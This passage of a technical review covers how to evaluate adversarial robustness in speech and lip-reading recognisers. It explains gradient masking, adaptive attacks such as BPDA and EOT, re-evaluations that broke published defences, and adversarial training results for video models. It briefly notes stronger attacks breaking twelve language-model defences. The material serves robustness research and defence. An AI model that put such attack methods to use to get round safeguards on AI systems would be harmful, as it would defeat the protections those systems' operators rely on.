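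An evaluation must attack everything between the submitted clip and the final output. If a detector rejects suspicious clips, the attacker has to fool the recogniser and the detector with the same perturbation, and the evaluator should measure how often this succeeds. Even then, a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is robust on a clip, because proof requires showing that no perturbation would succeed.

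### Do real attackers have this much access?

Some security researchers think all this prepares for an attacker who rarely exists. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who collaborated with industry and couldn't identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real-world cases and notes that academics staged some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector, and that attackers can't freely adjust the properties of network traffic because those properties constrain each other. It concludes that the drawbacks of most defences in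 network intrusion detection outweigh their benefits.

This objection is weaker for speech. Transcription services accept files from the public and return text, so attackers can query them, and many research models have public weights. An attacker who edits a recording can also change each sample independently. Attackers don't need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, and Alzantot and colleagues' attack on spoken commands also worked without gradients. A system that resists every white-box attack within a given budget also resists every black-box attack within it, but one that resists every black-box attack may not resist every white-box attack.

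The objection does bear on whether a defence is worth deploying. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are very unlikely and errors do little harm, a defence may not justify any loss of clean accuracy. A defender can also make a narrower claim, for example that the system resists attackers who lack the weights. Athalye and colleagues would still assume that such an attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the system. They also oppose artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, since a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust.

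Looking for the worst case can also reveal rare failures when security isn't the concern. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a directed search may find it quickly. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to say whether they are studying real-world security or trying to understand the models, so that readers can judge the work accordingly.

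### Gradient masking, and a rounding example

A defence causes gradient masking when it deprives an attack of useful gradients without removing the model's errors. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes. Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative. Others use randomness, so the gradient differs from run to run. Others involve very long computations, which can make the gradient shrink to nearly zero or grow extremely large.

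Rounding is a simple case of a step with no usable derivative. Let a defence round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 8, with ties going up:

$$Q(x)=8\left\lfloor\frac{x}{8}+\frac12\right\rfloor$$

Whole numbers from 92 to 99 become 96, and 100 becomes 104. The function is flat except at the jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A recogniser might take a single brightness value as input and output the wrong word whenever the rounded value exceeds 100. If the clip's value is 99 and the attacker may change it by up to 4, FGSM computes a perturbation of zero, because by the chain rule the gradient at the input contains the factor $Q'(99)=0$. The evaluator would record a successful defence, even though changing 99 to 100 moves the rounded value from 96 to 104 and produces the wrong word.

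PGD's random start could find that change by chance when the input has only one value. It is much less likely to do so on a word clip with 224,576 values, where random changes mostly cancel each other out.

The standard answer is to approximate the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call their method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence when computing the output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Since $Q(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest replacement has a derivative of 1:

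$$\nabla_{x}J\big(f(Q(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_{u}J\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=Q(x)}$$

In the example, the gradient now points upwards and one step of size 1 reaches 100. The attacker must keep the real rounding in the forward computation. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement for both the forward and backward computations, their attacks became far less effective or failed.

A zero gradient is poor evidence of safety because rounding cancels many changes, such as 93 to 99, but enlarges others. Suppose brightness values are evenly spread, the rounding levels are 8 apart, and an attacker can raise each value by up to 1. One value in eight crosses into the next level and rises by 8, so the average rise is $\tfrac18\times8=1$, the same as without rounding. With a budget of 4, half the values cross and the average rise is 4. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, rounding therefore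 doesn't reduce the attack's average effect. Real networks aren't linear, so only an attack can show how much rounding helps them.

Gradient approximation often works on images, but Chen and colleagues could not break some audio compression formats with it. Such a failure does not settle whether the defence is robust, so the evaluator should try a better approximation or an attack that needs no gradient.

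### Averaging over randomness

If a defence makes random choices $r$ on each run, the attacker can compute the gradient for several draws and average them. This method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[J(f_r(\mathbf{x}),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}J\big(f_{r_i}(\mathbf{x}),y\big)$$

If half the draws of a defence's random numbers give a gradient of +3 for some pixel and half give −1, an attacker who looks at one draw moves the pixel the wrong way half the time. The average of many draws is close to +1, which gives the right direction. To compute this average, the attacker needs to know how the defence generates its random numbers, but not which ones it will generate next.

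The developers of a defence that randomly switches off parts of an image classifier tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using ten random draws of the defence at each step. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1 (about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255).

The same approach defeated a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an image as fooled only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten runs, a test that a perturbation with a 90% success rate would pass only 35% of the time. An attacker who needs only one wrong transcript can use a much less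 reliable perturbation, so researchers testing randomised defences need to report how many runs the attack had to succeed in.

### How masking shows up in results

Gradient masking often shows in a paper's own results. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred or black-box one, an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. If the results contradict any of these expectations, the attack probably needs fixing.

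Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, shows the first of these signs. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Perturbations transferred from another model reduced accuracy further, to 67%, which should have been a warning. Athalye and colleagues then used gradient approximation to reduce accuracy to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

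Accuracy should also fall to chance when the attacker's budget is very large. If every value may change by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any clip into uniform grey. A lip-reading model choosing among 500 equally common words can then score at most about 0.2%, the rate for guessing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) discusses an image defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy at such a budget. Its developers wrote that accuracy fell rapidly to near zero as the budget grew, and took this as evidence that they had avoided gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the remaining accuracy. They removed numerically unstable steps from the gradient calculation, improved the attack further, and reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

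### Two rounds of re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the study's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up, although one paper had claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

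Researchers responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen defences from the main conferences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one, using existing techniques. Many developers had reused an "adaptive" attack designed for an earlier defence without working out what their own defence required. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

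Some evaluations had simply stopped too early. One defence combined several image classifiers and trained them to differ in how they ranked the wrong labels. Its developers reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, after attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack, added to those above it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' version | 48% |
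| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Further attempts with the second attack | 0% |

That sequence required no special insight into the defence. An adaptive attack must also be strong, and an evaluator who runs too few steps can make the same mistake as one who leaves out the defence.

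### The temporal-dependency detector

The one speech defence among the thirteen was a detector that compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript, and flags the recording if they differ too much. Its developers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of which was almost what Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. But that attack sometimes failed to fool the detector even with no limit on the noise. The attack had to be faulty, because an attacker who can add any amount of noise can replace the recording entirely. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an implementation problem but couldn't confirm it, because the developers hadn't released the attack's code.

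Their own attack minimised two transcription losses together:

$$J\big(f(\mathbf{x}'),z\big)+J\big(f(\mathbf{x}'_{\text{pre}}),z_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}'$ is the perturbed recording, $\mathbf{x}'_{\text{pre}}$ its first part, $z$ the attacker's sentence and $z_{\text{pre}}$ the start of that sentence. At each step, the attacker cuts $z_{\text{pre}}$ to the length of the text the recogniser currently produces for the first part. If the target is "open the door" and the first part yields seven characters, $z_{\text{pre}}$ is "open th". Using the start of the current full transcript instead would make the two losses pull the recording towards different transcripts, because the full transcript is still wrong early in the attack.

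The hardest version of the detector cut the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length. Tramèr and colleagues optimised their attack for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and found that it also worked at the points in between. Whenever the recogniser output the target and the two transcripts agreed exactly, the researchers lowered the noise limit and continued optimising.

Every attack produced the target sentence and fooled the detector. As in Carlini and Wagner's test, the noise limit wasn't fixed, so the useful measure is how much noise the attack needed. The median peak change was 46 units on the 16-bit audio scale, compared with 41 for the recogniser alone. With the detector, the attacker therefore needed noise about 12% larger in amplitude, or 1 dB louder.

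### The mixed-precision ensemble EMPIR

EMPIR takes the majority vote of three image classifiers that store their numbers at different levels of precision, on the idea that a perturbation that fools one may not fool the others. In the CIFAR-10 version, one classifier uses full precision, one uses 4 bits for its weights and 2 bits for its internal signals, and one uses 2 bits for both.

The developers had already included gradient approximation for the low-precision steps, and they reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three classifiers' probabilities and ran PGD on the average for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the developers' budget.

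The attack uses this loss because it is simple, even though it doesn't match a majority vote. Suppose two classifiers give the wrong label 55% probability and the right one 45%, while the third gives the right label 95%. The wrong label wins the vote by two to one, but the right label has the higher average probability, at 62%. An attacker who optimises the average would keep altering an image that already fools the system. A better loss might have reduced accuracy further, but the simple one was enough to overturn the claim.

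Varying a model's precision has since reappeared in speech recognition. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that an attack computed jointly across all their precision settings succeeded every time.

### Checking the attack itself

Recent guidance still calls for adaptive attacks but puts more emphasis on whether the attacks work. Rando and colleagues say robustness to small perturbations is still "largely unsolved" and many evaluations lack rigour. The problem extends to language models, where stronger attacks broke twelve published defences, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

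To check that an attack works, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended model so that adversarial perturbations are certain to exist, then running the attack on it. If the attack misses them, its failure on the original defence is weak evidence of robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in a recent image defence and warns that adaptive evaluations can themselves contain bugs. Even standard attacks vary in quality between software packages. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares implementations under one protocol.

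Fixed test suites and public leaderboards make results easier to compare, but they can't replace an attack designed for the defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds evidence that passing a fixed suite doesn't prove a defence is safe. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that earlier leaderboards barred defences with random or non-differentiable parts because they were hard to evaluate. That rule would have excluded the many speech defences that use compression or randomness.

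### What a result must state

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a testable robustness claim, which is 90% accuracy within an L-infinity budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. A reader would need more detail to compare it with other results.

| Item | What to report for speech or lip-reading |
|---|---|
| Budget | The norm and the scale of the values, with separate limits for sound and picture |
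| Target | Whether the attack was targeted, how the evaluator chose the target texts, and what counted as success |
| Steps | Number and size of steps, restarts, and random draws per step |
| Attacker's knowledge | Access to the weights, the defence and its source of randomness, and the number of queries |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy or WER on unperturbed clips, with and without the defence |
| Sample size | Number of clips, speakers and target texts |

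The number of steps used in an attack means little without evidence that it was enough. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling it and checking that the attack doesn't improve. They also recommend combining different attacks clip by clip, so that a clip counts in the defence's favour only if none of the attacks fools the model on it. If one attack succeeds on 40 clips out of 100 and another succeeds on a different 40, each leaves 60% accuracy on its own, but together they leave 20%.

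Clean accuracy shows how much a defence worsens recognition of unattacked clips. It matters because a recogniser that outputs the same word for every clip is perfectly stable under attack but useless. For a detector, the corresponding figure is how often it rejects genuine clips.

Adaptive attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on few clips. At 60% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 clips and 3 points with 1,000. If an attack fails on all 100 clips, its true success rate could still be about 3%. These figures assume independent clips, but clips of the same speaker resemble each other, so a test on a few GRID speakers has a larger margin of error than a test on the same number of independent clips.

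## Adversarial training for video and lip-reading models

In Athalye and colleagues' 2018 re-evaluation, the two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training. This method trains the recogniser on perturbed clips with their correct labels, which changes its weights rather than adding a processing step in front of it. Several studies have tried it on video classifiers and found limited gains. There is much less evidence for lip-reading, where the closest study used a different training technique and a weak attack.

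### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on clean clips small. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst version of each clip that the budget permits:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\Big[\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\epsilon}J\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training clips. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the clips that this attack produces. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers usually approximate it with PGD. One training step goes as follows:

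1. Take a batch of clips and their correct labels.
2. Give each clip a random starting perturbation within the budget.
3. Run the perturbed clips through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, leaving the weights alone.
4. Move each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and project the perturbation back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken $K$ steps.
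6. Run the final perturbed clips through the model, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

Because the weights have changed, the same clip needs a new perturbation the next time it is used in training. Step 6 treats the perturbation as fixed, which gives the right gradient for the outer problem if PGD has found the worst perturbation. If PGD finds a much weaker one, the model trains on easier clips than a real attacker would send.

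### The cost of training

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per clip, while adversarial training with a $K$-step attack needs $K+1$ of each. With a 10-step attack, one epoch over the 488,766 training clips of LRW goes from about 0.49 million forward-backward passes to 5.4 million, or from 14 million frames processed to 156 million.

The factor of 11 is slightly too high, because an attack step doesn't need the weight gradients. If the forward pass, the weight gradients and the activation gradients each take about one unit of compute, ten attack steps and one training step take $10\times2+3=23$ units. An ordinary training step takes 3, so the factor is closer to 8.

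Adversarial training multiplies training time by the same factor for lip-reading models as for image models, but lip-reading models take longer to train to begin with. *Spatio Temporal Fusion Based Convolutional Sequence Learning for Lip Reading* (2019) reports that its sentence-level model ordinarily takes seven days to train. An earlier Transformer model took 22 days on a single GPU, 14 for the feature extractor and 8 for the Transformer that produces the text. If adversarial training takes eleven times as long, the first model would need 77 days and the second 242. Newer hardware would shorten both times, but the estimate for the second model may still be too low. When developers train its Transformer on clean clips, they can compute each clip's features once and reuse them. An attack changes the pixels, so the feature extractor has to run again at every attack step.

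### Choosing the attack to train on

Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, studied how the details of the inner attack affect the trained model. They pretrained 3D ResNeXt-101, a deep 3D convolutional network, on more than 650,000 videos. They then fine-tuned it on UCF101, which contains 13,320 videos of 101 human actions, including 3,783 held out for testing. The model correctly classified 92.3% of clean test videos, but only 2.65% under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

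The attack needed careful tuning. PGD raised the loss most within a narrow range of step sizes, and the best size grew linearly with the budget:

$$\hat\alpha\approx0.2\,(\epsilon+1)$$

This gives a step of 1 for a budget of 4 and 1.8 for a budget of 8. Much smaller steps made the attack very weak. Increasing the step size beyond $2\epsilon$ had no further effect, because any such step moves a pixel past the edge of the budget and the projection returns it to the edge. An evaluator who chooses the step size carelessly can therefore overstate a model's robustness.

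Kinfu and Vidal then trained models in several ways and attacked each with PGD at the tuned step size, the strongest attack in this comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Budget 8, tuned step (1.8) | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Budget 8, half the tuned step | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
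| Budget 8, step of 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Budget 4, step of 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| Budget 12, step of 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Budget falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

They conclude that training on weaker attacks gives a better defence. The results support this for the step size but much less clearly for the budget. Against attacks with a budget of 8, training with a budget of 8 and a step of 8 did better than training with a budget of 4 (23.3% vs. 19.9%).

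The tuned step may have done poorly simply because the network largely failed to learn the task. It recognised only 28.8% of clean videos, perhaps because the attack was too strong from the start of training. The results for changing budgets fit this explanation. Raising the budget gradually, which Kinfu and Vidal call curriculum adversarial training, gave the best accuracy at every attack budget in the table, while lowering it gradually did much worse. Even with the rising budget, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened as training went on, so the model was partly memorising its training set.

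### Training with a single attack step

Training with a one-step attack needs two passes per clip instead of eleven, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist that attack and little else.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $m(\delta)$ be the score of the correct word minus the highest score of any other word when one brightness value rises by $\delta$, and suppose that for $0\le\delta\le8$

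$$m(\delta)=2-\frac{\delta(8-\delta)}{5}$$

The recogniser is right as long as $m$ is positive. On the clean clip $m=2$, and the slope there is negative, so FGSM with a budget of 8 raises the value by the full 8. But $m(8)$ is also 2, so the recogniser still outputs the correct word. An attack with steps of 2 reaches $m(2)=-0.4$ on its first step, and every change between about 1.6 and 6.4 causes an error. Training on changes of exactly 8 would never expose those errors.

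Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, tried to make single-step adversarial training work for video. Their method, VFAT-WS, blurs each frame to get its low frequencies (broad shapes) and treats the remainder as its high frequencies (edges and fine texture). It then shifts the high-frequency parts by several frames (six in the chosen setting) and adds them back to the unshifted low-frequency parts. The fine texture no longer matches its frame, which discourages the model from relying on it. They reason that adversarial perturbations lie mostly in the high frequencies, while the meaning of a video lies mainly in the low ones.

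This is the weak alteration. A strong alteration uses more blur and a larger shift, and also mixes in high-frequency detail from other videos. The method makes both versions of each clip, attacks both with a single PGD step, and minimises

$$L=(1-\lambda)L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,(D_{\text{weak}}+\mu D_{\text{strong}})$$

with $\lambda=\mu=0.8$. The term $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the weakly altered clips, with and without the adversarial perturbation. $D_{\text{weak}}$ measures how much the perturbation changes the model's predictions for the weakly altered clip. $D_{\text{strong}}$ compares the predictions for the perturbed, strongly altered clip with those for the unperturbed, weakly altered one. Both use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

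They trained three models with a budget of 8/255 on UCF-101 and on HMDB-51, a set of about 7,000 videos of 51 actions. Their strongest general test was AutoAttack, a standard package that combines several attacks, sets its own step sizes and includes one attack that needs no gradients. For 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101, accuracy in per cent and training time were:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 10/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes |
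|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | – |
| Multi-step PGD | 42.5 | 30.4 | 24.5 | 102 |
| VFAT-WS | 44.5 | 35.7 | 31.3 | 40 |

The reported speed-up of nearly 490% compares VFAT-WS with OUD, a defence that adds a restoration network. VFAT-WS is about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary multi-step training. In a test that removed parts of the method, single-step training alone kept about 20% accuracy at 16/255, less than the multi-step model. Adding the weak alteration raised this to about 27%, and the full method reached about 32%. The gain in robustness therefore comes from the alterations and the consistency terms. These might also improve multi-step training, in which case the main advantage of single-step training would be speed.

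Some of the other results are hard to believe. On HMDB-51, the multi-step ResNet-18 scored 15.7% on clean videos but 26.4% under PGD at 10/255. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy on the same clips, because leaving a clip unchanged is always within the attack budget. The Video Swin Transformer has the same problem on UCF-101, where it scored 40.2% on clean videos and 43.7% under PGD after multi-step training. The clean and attacked tests may have used different clips or settings, or the attack may have been faulty. The AutoAttack figures are below the clean ones and are the better guide, but the PGD results weaken confidence in the whole evaluation.

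The pre-activation version of ResNet-18, trained with VFAT-WS, kept 39.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 10/255 and 37.6% at 16/255, a surprisingly small drop. A longer attack designed around this training method would show whether that robustness is real.

### Perturbations the model didn't train on

A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may have no protection against large changes to a few. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, measured this on UCF-101, also with 3D ResNeXt-101, using 40 frames of 112 by 112 pixels per video. They ran four untargeted white-box attacks of five steps each:

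- PGD changes every pixel by up to 4/255.
- The rectangle attack gives a patch of 30 by 30 pixels in each frame, 7% of the picture, any values at all.
- The framing attack does the same to a border 10 pixels wide, which makes up about a third of the picture.
- The salt-and-pepper attack does the same to 100 scattered pixels in each frame, less than 1% of the picture.

The last column of the table gives the share of videos that the model recognised both clean and under all four attacks.

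| Training | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Framing | Salt-and-pepper | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| On PGD | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
| On rectangles | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| On framing | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 2.1 |
| On salt-and-pepper | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 | 0.2 |
| On clean, PGD and rectangles, losses added | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
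| MultiBN | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |

Training on PGD attacks helped against scattered pixels but hardly at all against rectangles, and the model did slightly worse against framing than an undefended one. Protection can also transfer in only one direction. A model trained on rectangles reached 54.0% accuracy against framing, but one trained on framing reached 3.9% against rectangles.

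Lo and Patel propose MultiBN as a remedy. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features using averages collected during training. Clean and perturbed clips produce different averages, so a single set fits no kind of clip well. MultiBN keeps separate sets for clean clips, for PGD-like perturbations, and for patches or borders, and shares all the other weights. A smaller network estimates the type of each incoming clip and weights the three sets accordingly. With five attack steps for each of two perturbation types, plus one clean pass, each training step takes 13 passes, not counting the smaller network.

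The network that selects the normalisation is an obvious target. When Lo and Patel sent rectangle attacks through the normalisation meant for PGD, accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 65.6% through the correct one. They therefore tried an adaptive attack that also pushed the selecting network towards a wrong choice. It was weaker than their standard attack, which already ran through the whole system. This is some evidence for the defence, but an attack with two objectives may need many more steps than the five used in the main tests.

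The defence passed the usual checks for gradient masking, including an unbounded attack that reduced accuracy to zero. Kinfu and Vidal nevertheless describe the attacks in this work as weak. On HMDB-51, MultiBN recognised 51.1% of clean videos and 22.0% under PGD, but only 5.0% in all five conditions.

Kinfu and Vidal also trained one model on four kinds of perturbation, choosing more often the kinds that currently caused the highest loss. They tested it on 100 videos. Its accuracy against those four kinds was between 67.5% and 80.2%, compared with 7% or less for the ordinary model. They did not train it on a fifth kind, the flickering attack, which slightly shifts the colour of each whole frame. Accuracy against that attack rose only from 42.3% to 53.1%.

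Wang and colleagues report much better protection against attacks not seen in training. Their ResNet-18, trained only on multi-step PGD, kept 35.4% accuracy on UCF-101 against rectangle attacks and 24.4% against framing attacks. However, their rectangle attack seems to have been weaker than Lo and Patel's, since it left an undefended model with 15.3% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for Lo and Patel's.

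The perturbations that matter for a lip-reading model depend on where the attacker alters the video. Cropping to the mouth removes a border added around the original video but keeps a patch on the lips or chin. Training only on faint changes to every pixel will probably give little protection against such a patch.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unattacked clips. The model is trained to give the same output for every perturbation within the budget, which prevents it from using small details, including some that help tell two classes apart. The next table compares clean accuracy before and after training. It also lists robust accuracy at the stated budget, under the strongest attack each study reports that can change every pixel.

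| Training | Model and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinfu and Vidal, rising budget | 3D ResNeXt-101, UCF101 | 92.3% to 61.1% | 29.2% | Tuned PGD, 8/255 |
| Lo and Patel, PGD only | 3D ResNeXt-101, UCF-101 | 89.0% to 78.6% | 49.0% | Five-step PGD, 4/255 |
| Lo and Patel, MultiBN | 3D ResNeXt-101, UCF-101 | 89.0% to 74.2% | 44.6% | Five-step PGD, 4/255 |
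| Wang and colleagues, multi-step | 3D ResNet-18, HMDB-51 | 37.9% to 15.7% | 11.8% | AutoAttack, 10/255 |
| Wang and colleagues, VFAT-WS | 3D ResNet-18, HMDB-51 | 37.9% to 36.9% | 29.2% | AutoAttack, 10/255 |
| Wang and colleagues, VFAT-WS | Video Swin, UCF-101 | 59.9% to 61.7% | 46.2% | AutoAttack, 10/255 |

The budgets, attacks and starting models differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. Wang and colleagues' ordinary models are far less accurate on UCF-101 than the others, so they had less clean accuracy to lose. The small gain for Video Swin suggests the researchers' alterations also work as ordinary data augmentation, which can help a model that hasn't learned the task well.

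The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation used in training. Lo and Patel's model lost 10.4 points when trained on PGD and 4.4 points when trained on framing. Kinfu and Vidal's model, trained on four kinds of perturbation, dropped only from 93.0% to 92.6%. Three of those four kinds may leave much of the clip untouched, so the model can still use fine detail there.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean clips, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $p$ of all clips is under attack at a budget of 8, Kinfu and Vidal's ordinary model gets $92.3(1-p)+2.4p$ per cent right, and the one trained with a rising budget gets $61.1(1-p)+29.2p$ per cent. The trained model is more accurate only when $p$ exceeds 54%. For Lo and Patel's PGD-trained model, at the smaller budget of 4, the threshold is about 19%. Errors under attack may do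 more harm than ordinary errors. If each one counts ten times as much, the first threshold falls to about 10%, which could still be far above the share of attacked clips that a subtitling service receives.

Adversarial training could hurt lip-reading more than action recognition. An action recognition model can use water, a pool and large movements to identify swimming, but a lip-reading model has to distinguish words like "spend" and "spent", which look almost alike on the lips. Training it to ignore small changes might make it ignore some of the differences it needs to tell such words apart, though no study has directly measured this on a lip-reading model.

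Recent video classifiers are as vulnerable as older ones. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin et al., 2026) benchmarks 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. On 100 videos from Kinetics-400, an action-recognition dataset, a 20-step iterative FGSM attack at 8/255 reduced the average accuracy of undefended classifiers to 5.2%. All ten defences transform the input and none retrains the classifier, so the benchmark can't yet show how adversarial training compares on current models.

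### Mixup for lip-reading

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interference-Resistant and Low-Consumption Lip Recognition Method*, tested a change to training directly on word-level lip-readers. They used Mixup, which blends two training clips and their labels:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}=\lambda\mathbf{x}_i+(1-\lambda)\mathbf{x}_j\qquad\qquad\tilde{\mathbf{y}}=\lambda\mathbf{y}_i+(1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}_j$$

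The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.7$, a clip of "benefit" and a clip of "spend" are overlaid to make one clip, and its training target is 70% "benefit" and 30% "spend".

Unlike adversarial training, Mixup doesn't search for harmful changes to the clip, so it has no perturbation budget and needs about as many passes as ordinary training. There is still reason to expect some protection against FGSM. Jia and colleagues draw on a mathematical analysis that rewrites the Mixup loss as the ordinary loss plus terms that depend on how steeply the output changes with the input, and FGSM does less damage where these gradients are small. But Mixup smooths the model mainly along the directions from one training clip towards others, and an attacker looks for the most harmful direction overall.

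The experiments used LRW and LRW-1000, a Mandarin dataset of 718,018 samples from television in 1,000 word classes. The baseline was a 3D convolution followed by ResNet-18 and GRUs. For the FGSM tests, Jia and colleagues took 2,000 random test images from the two datasets.

| Training and test | LRW | LRW-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, clean | 83.0% | 38.2% |
| Baseline, FGSM | 75.2% | 31.9% |
| Mixup, FGSM | 85.0% | 40.2% |

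Mixup improved accuracy under attack by 9.8 and 8.3 percentage points. The Mixup model was more accurate under attack than the baseline was on clean clips, which would be surprising if the attack were strong.

FGSM is too weak to support the claim. In the invented example above, a recogniser passes FGSM at a budget of 8 and fails for most smaller changes. Ma and colleagues' audiovisual word recogniser showed a similar weakness, keeping some accuracy under FGSM and almost none under multi-step attacks. FGSM can prove that a model is vulnerable, but it tests only one perturbation per clip. If Mixup has changed the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean clip no longer points towards errors, FGSM's single step will miss errors that an attack would find by recomputing the gradient at each step.

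The FGSM attack was also mild. It reduced the undefended lip-reader's performance on LRW by only 7.8 points, whereas even the smallest attack budgets reduced that of Ma and colleagues' model by about 59 points. The comparison is rough because Ma and colleagues' model received perturbed sound as well as perturbed video, but it suggests that the FGSM attack used a small budget. Jia and colleagues don't state the budget for the results in the table. They describe a plot of accuracy against attack size as a lip-reading result, but its caption gives the dataset as SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

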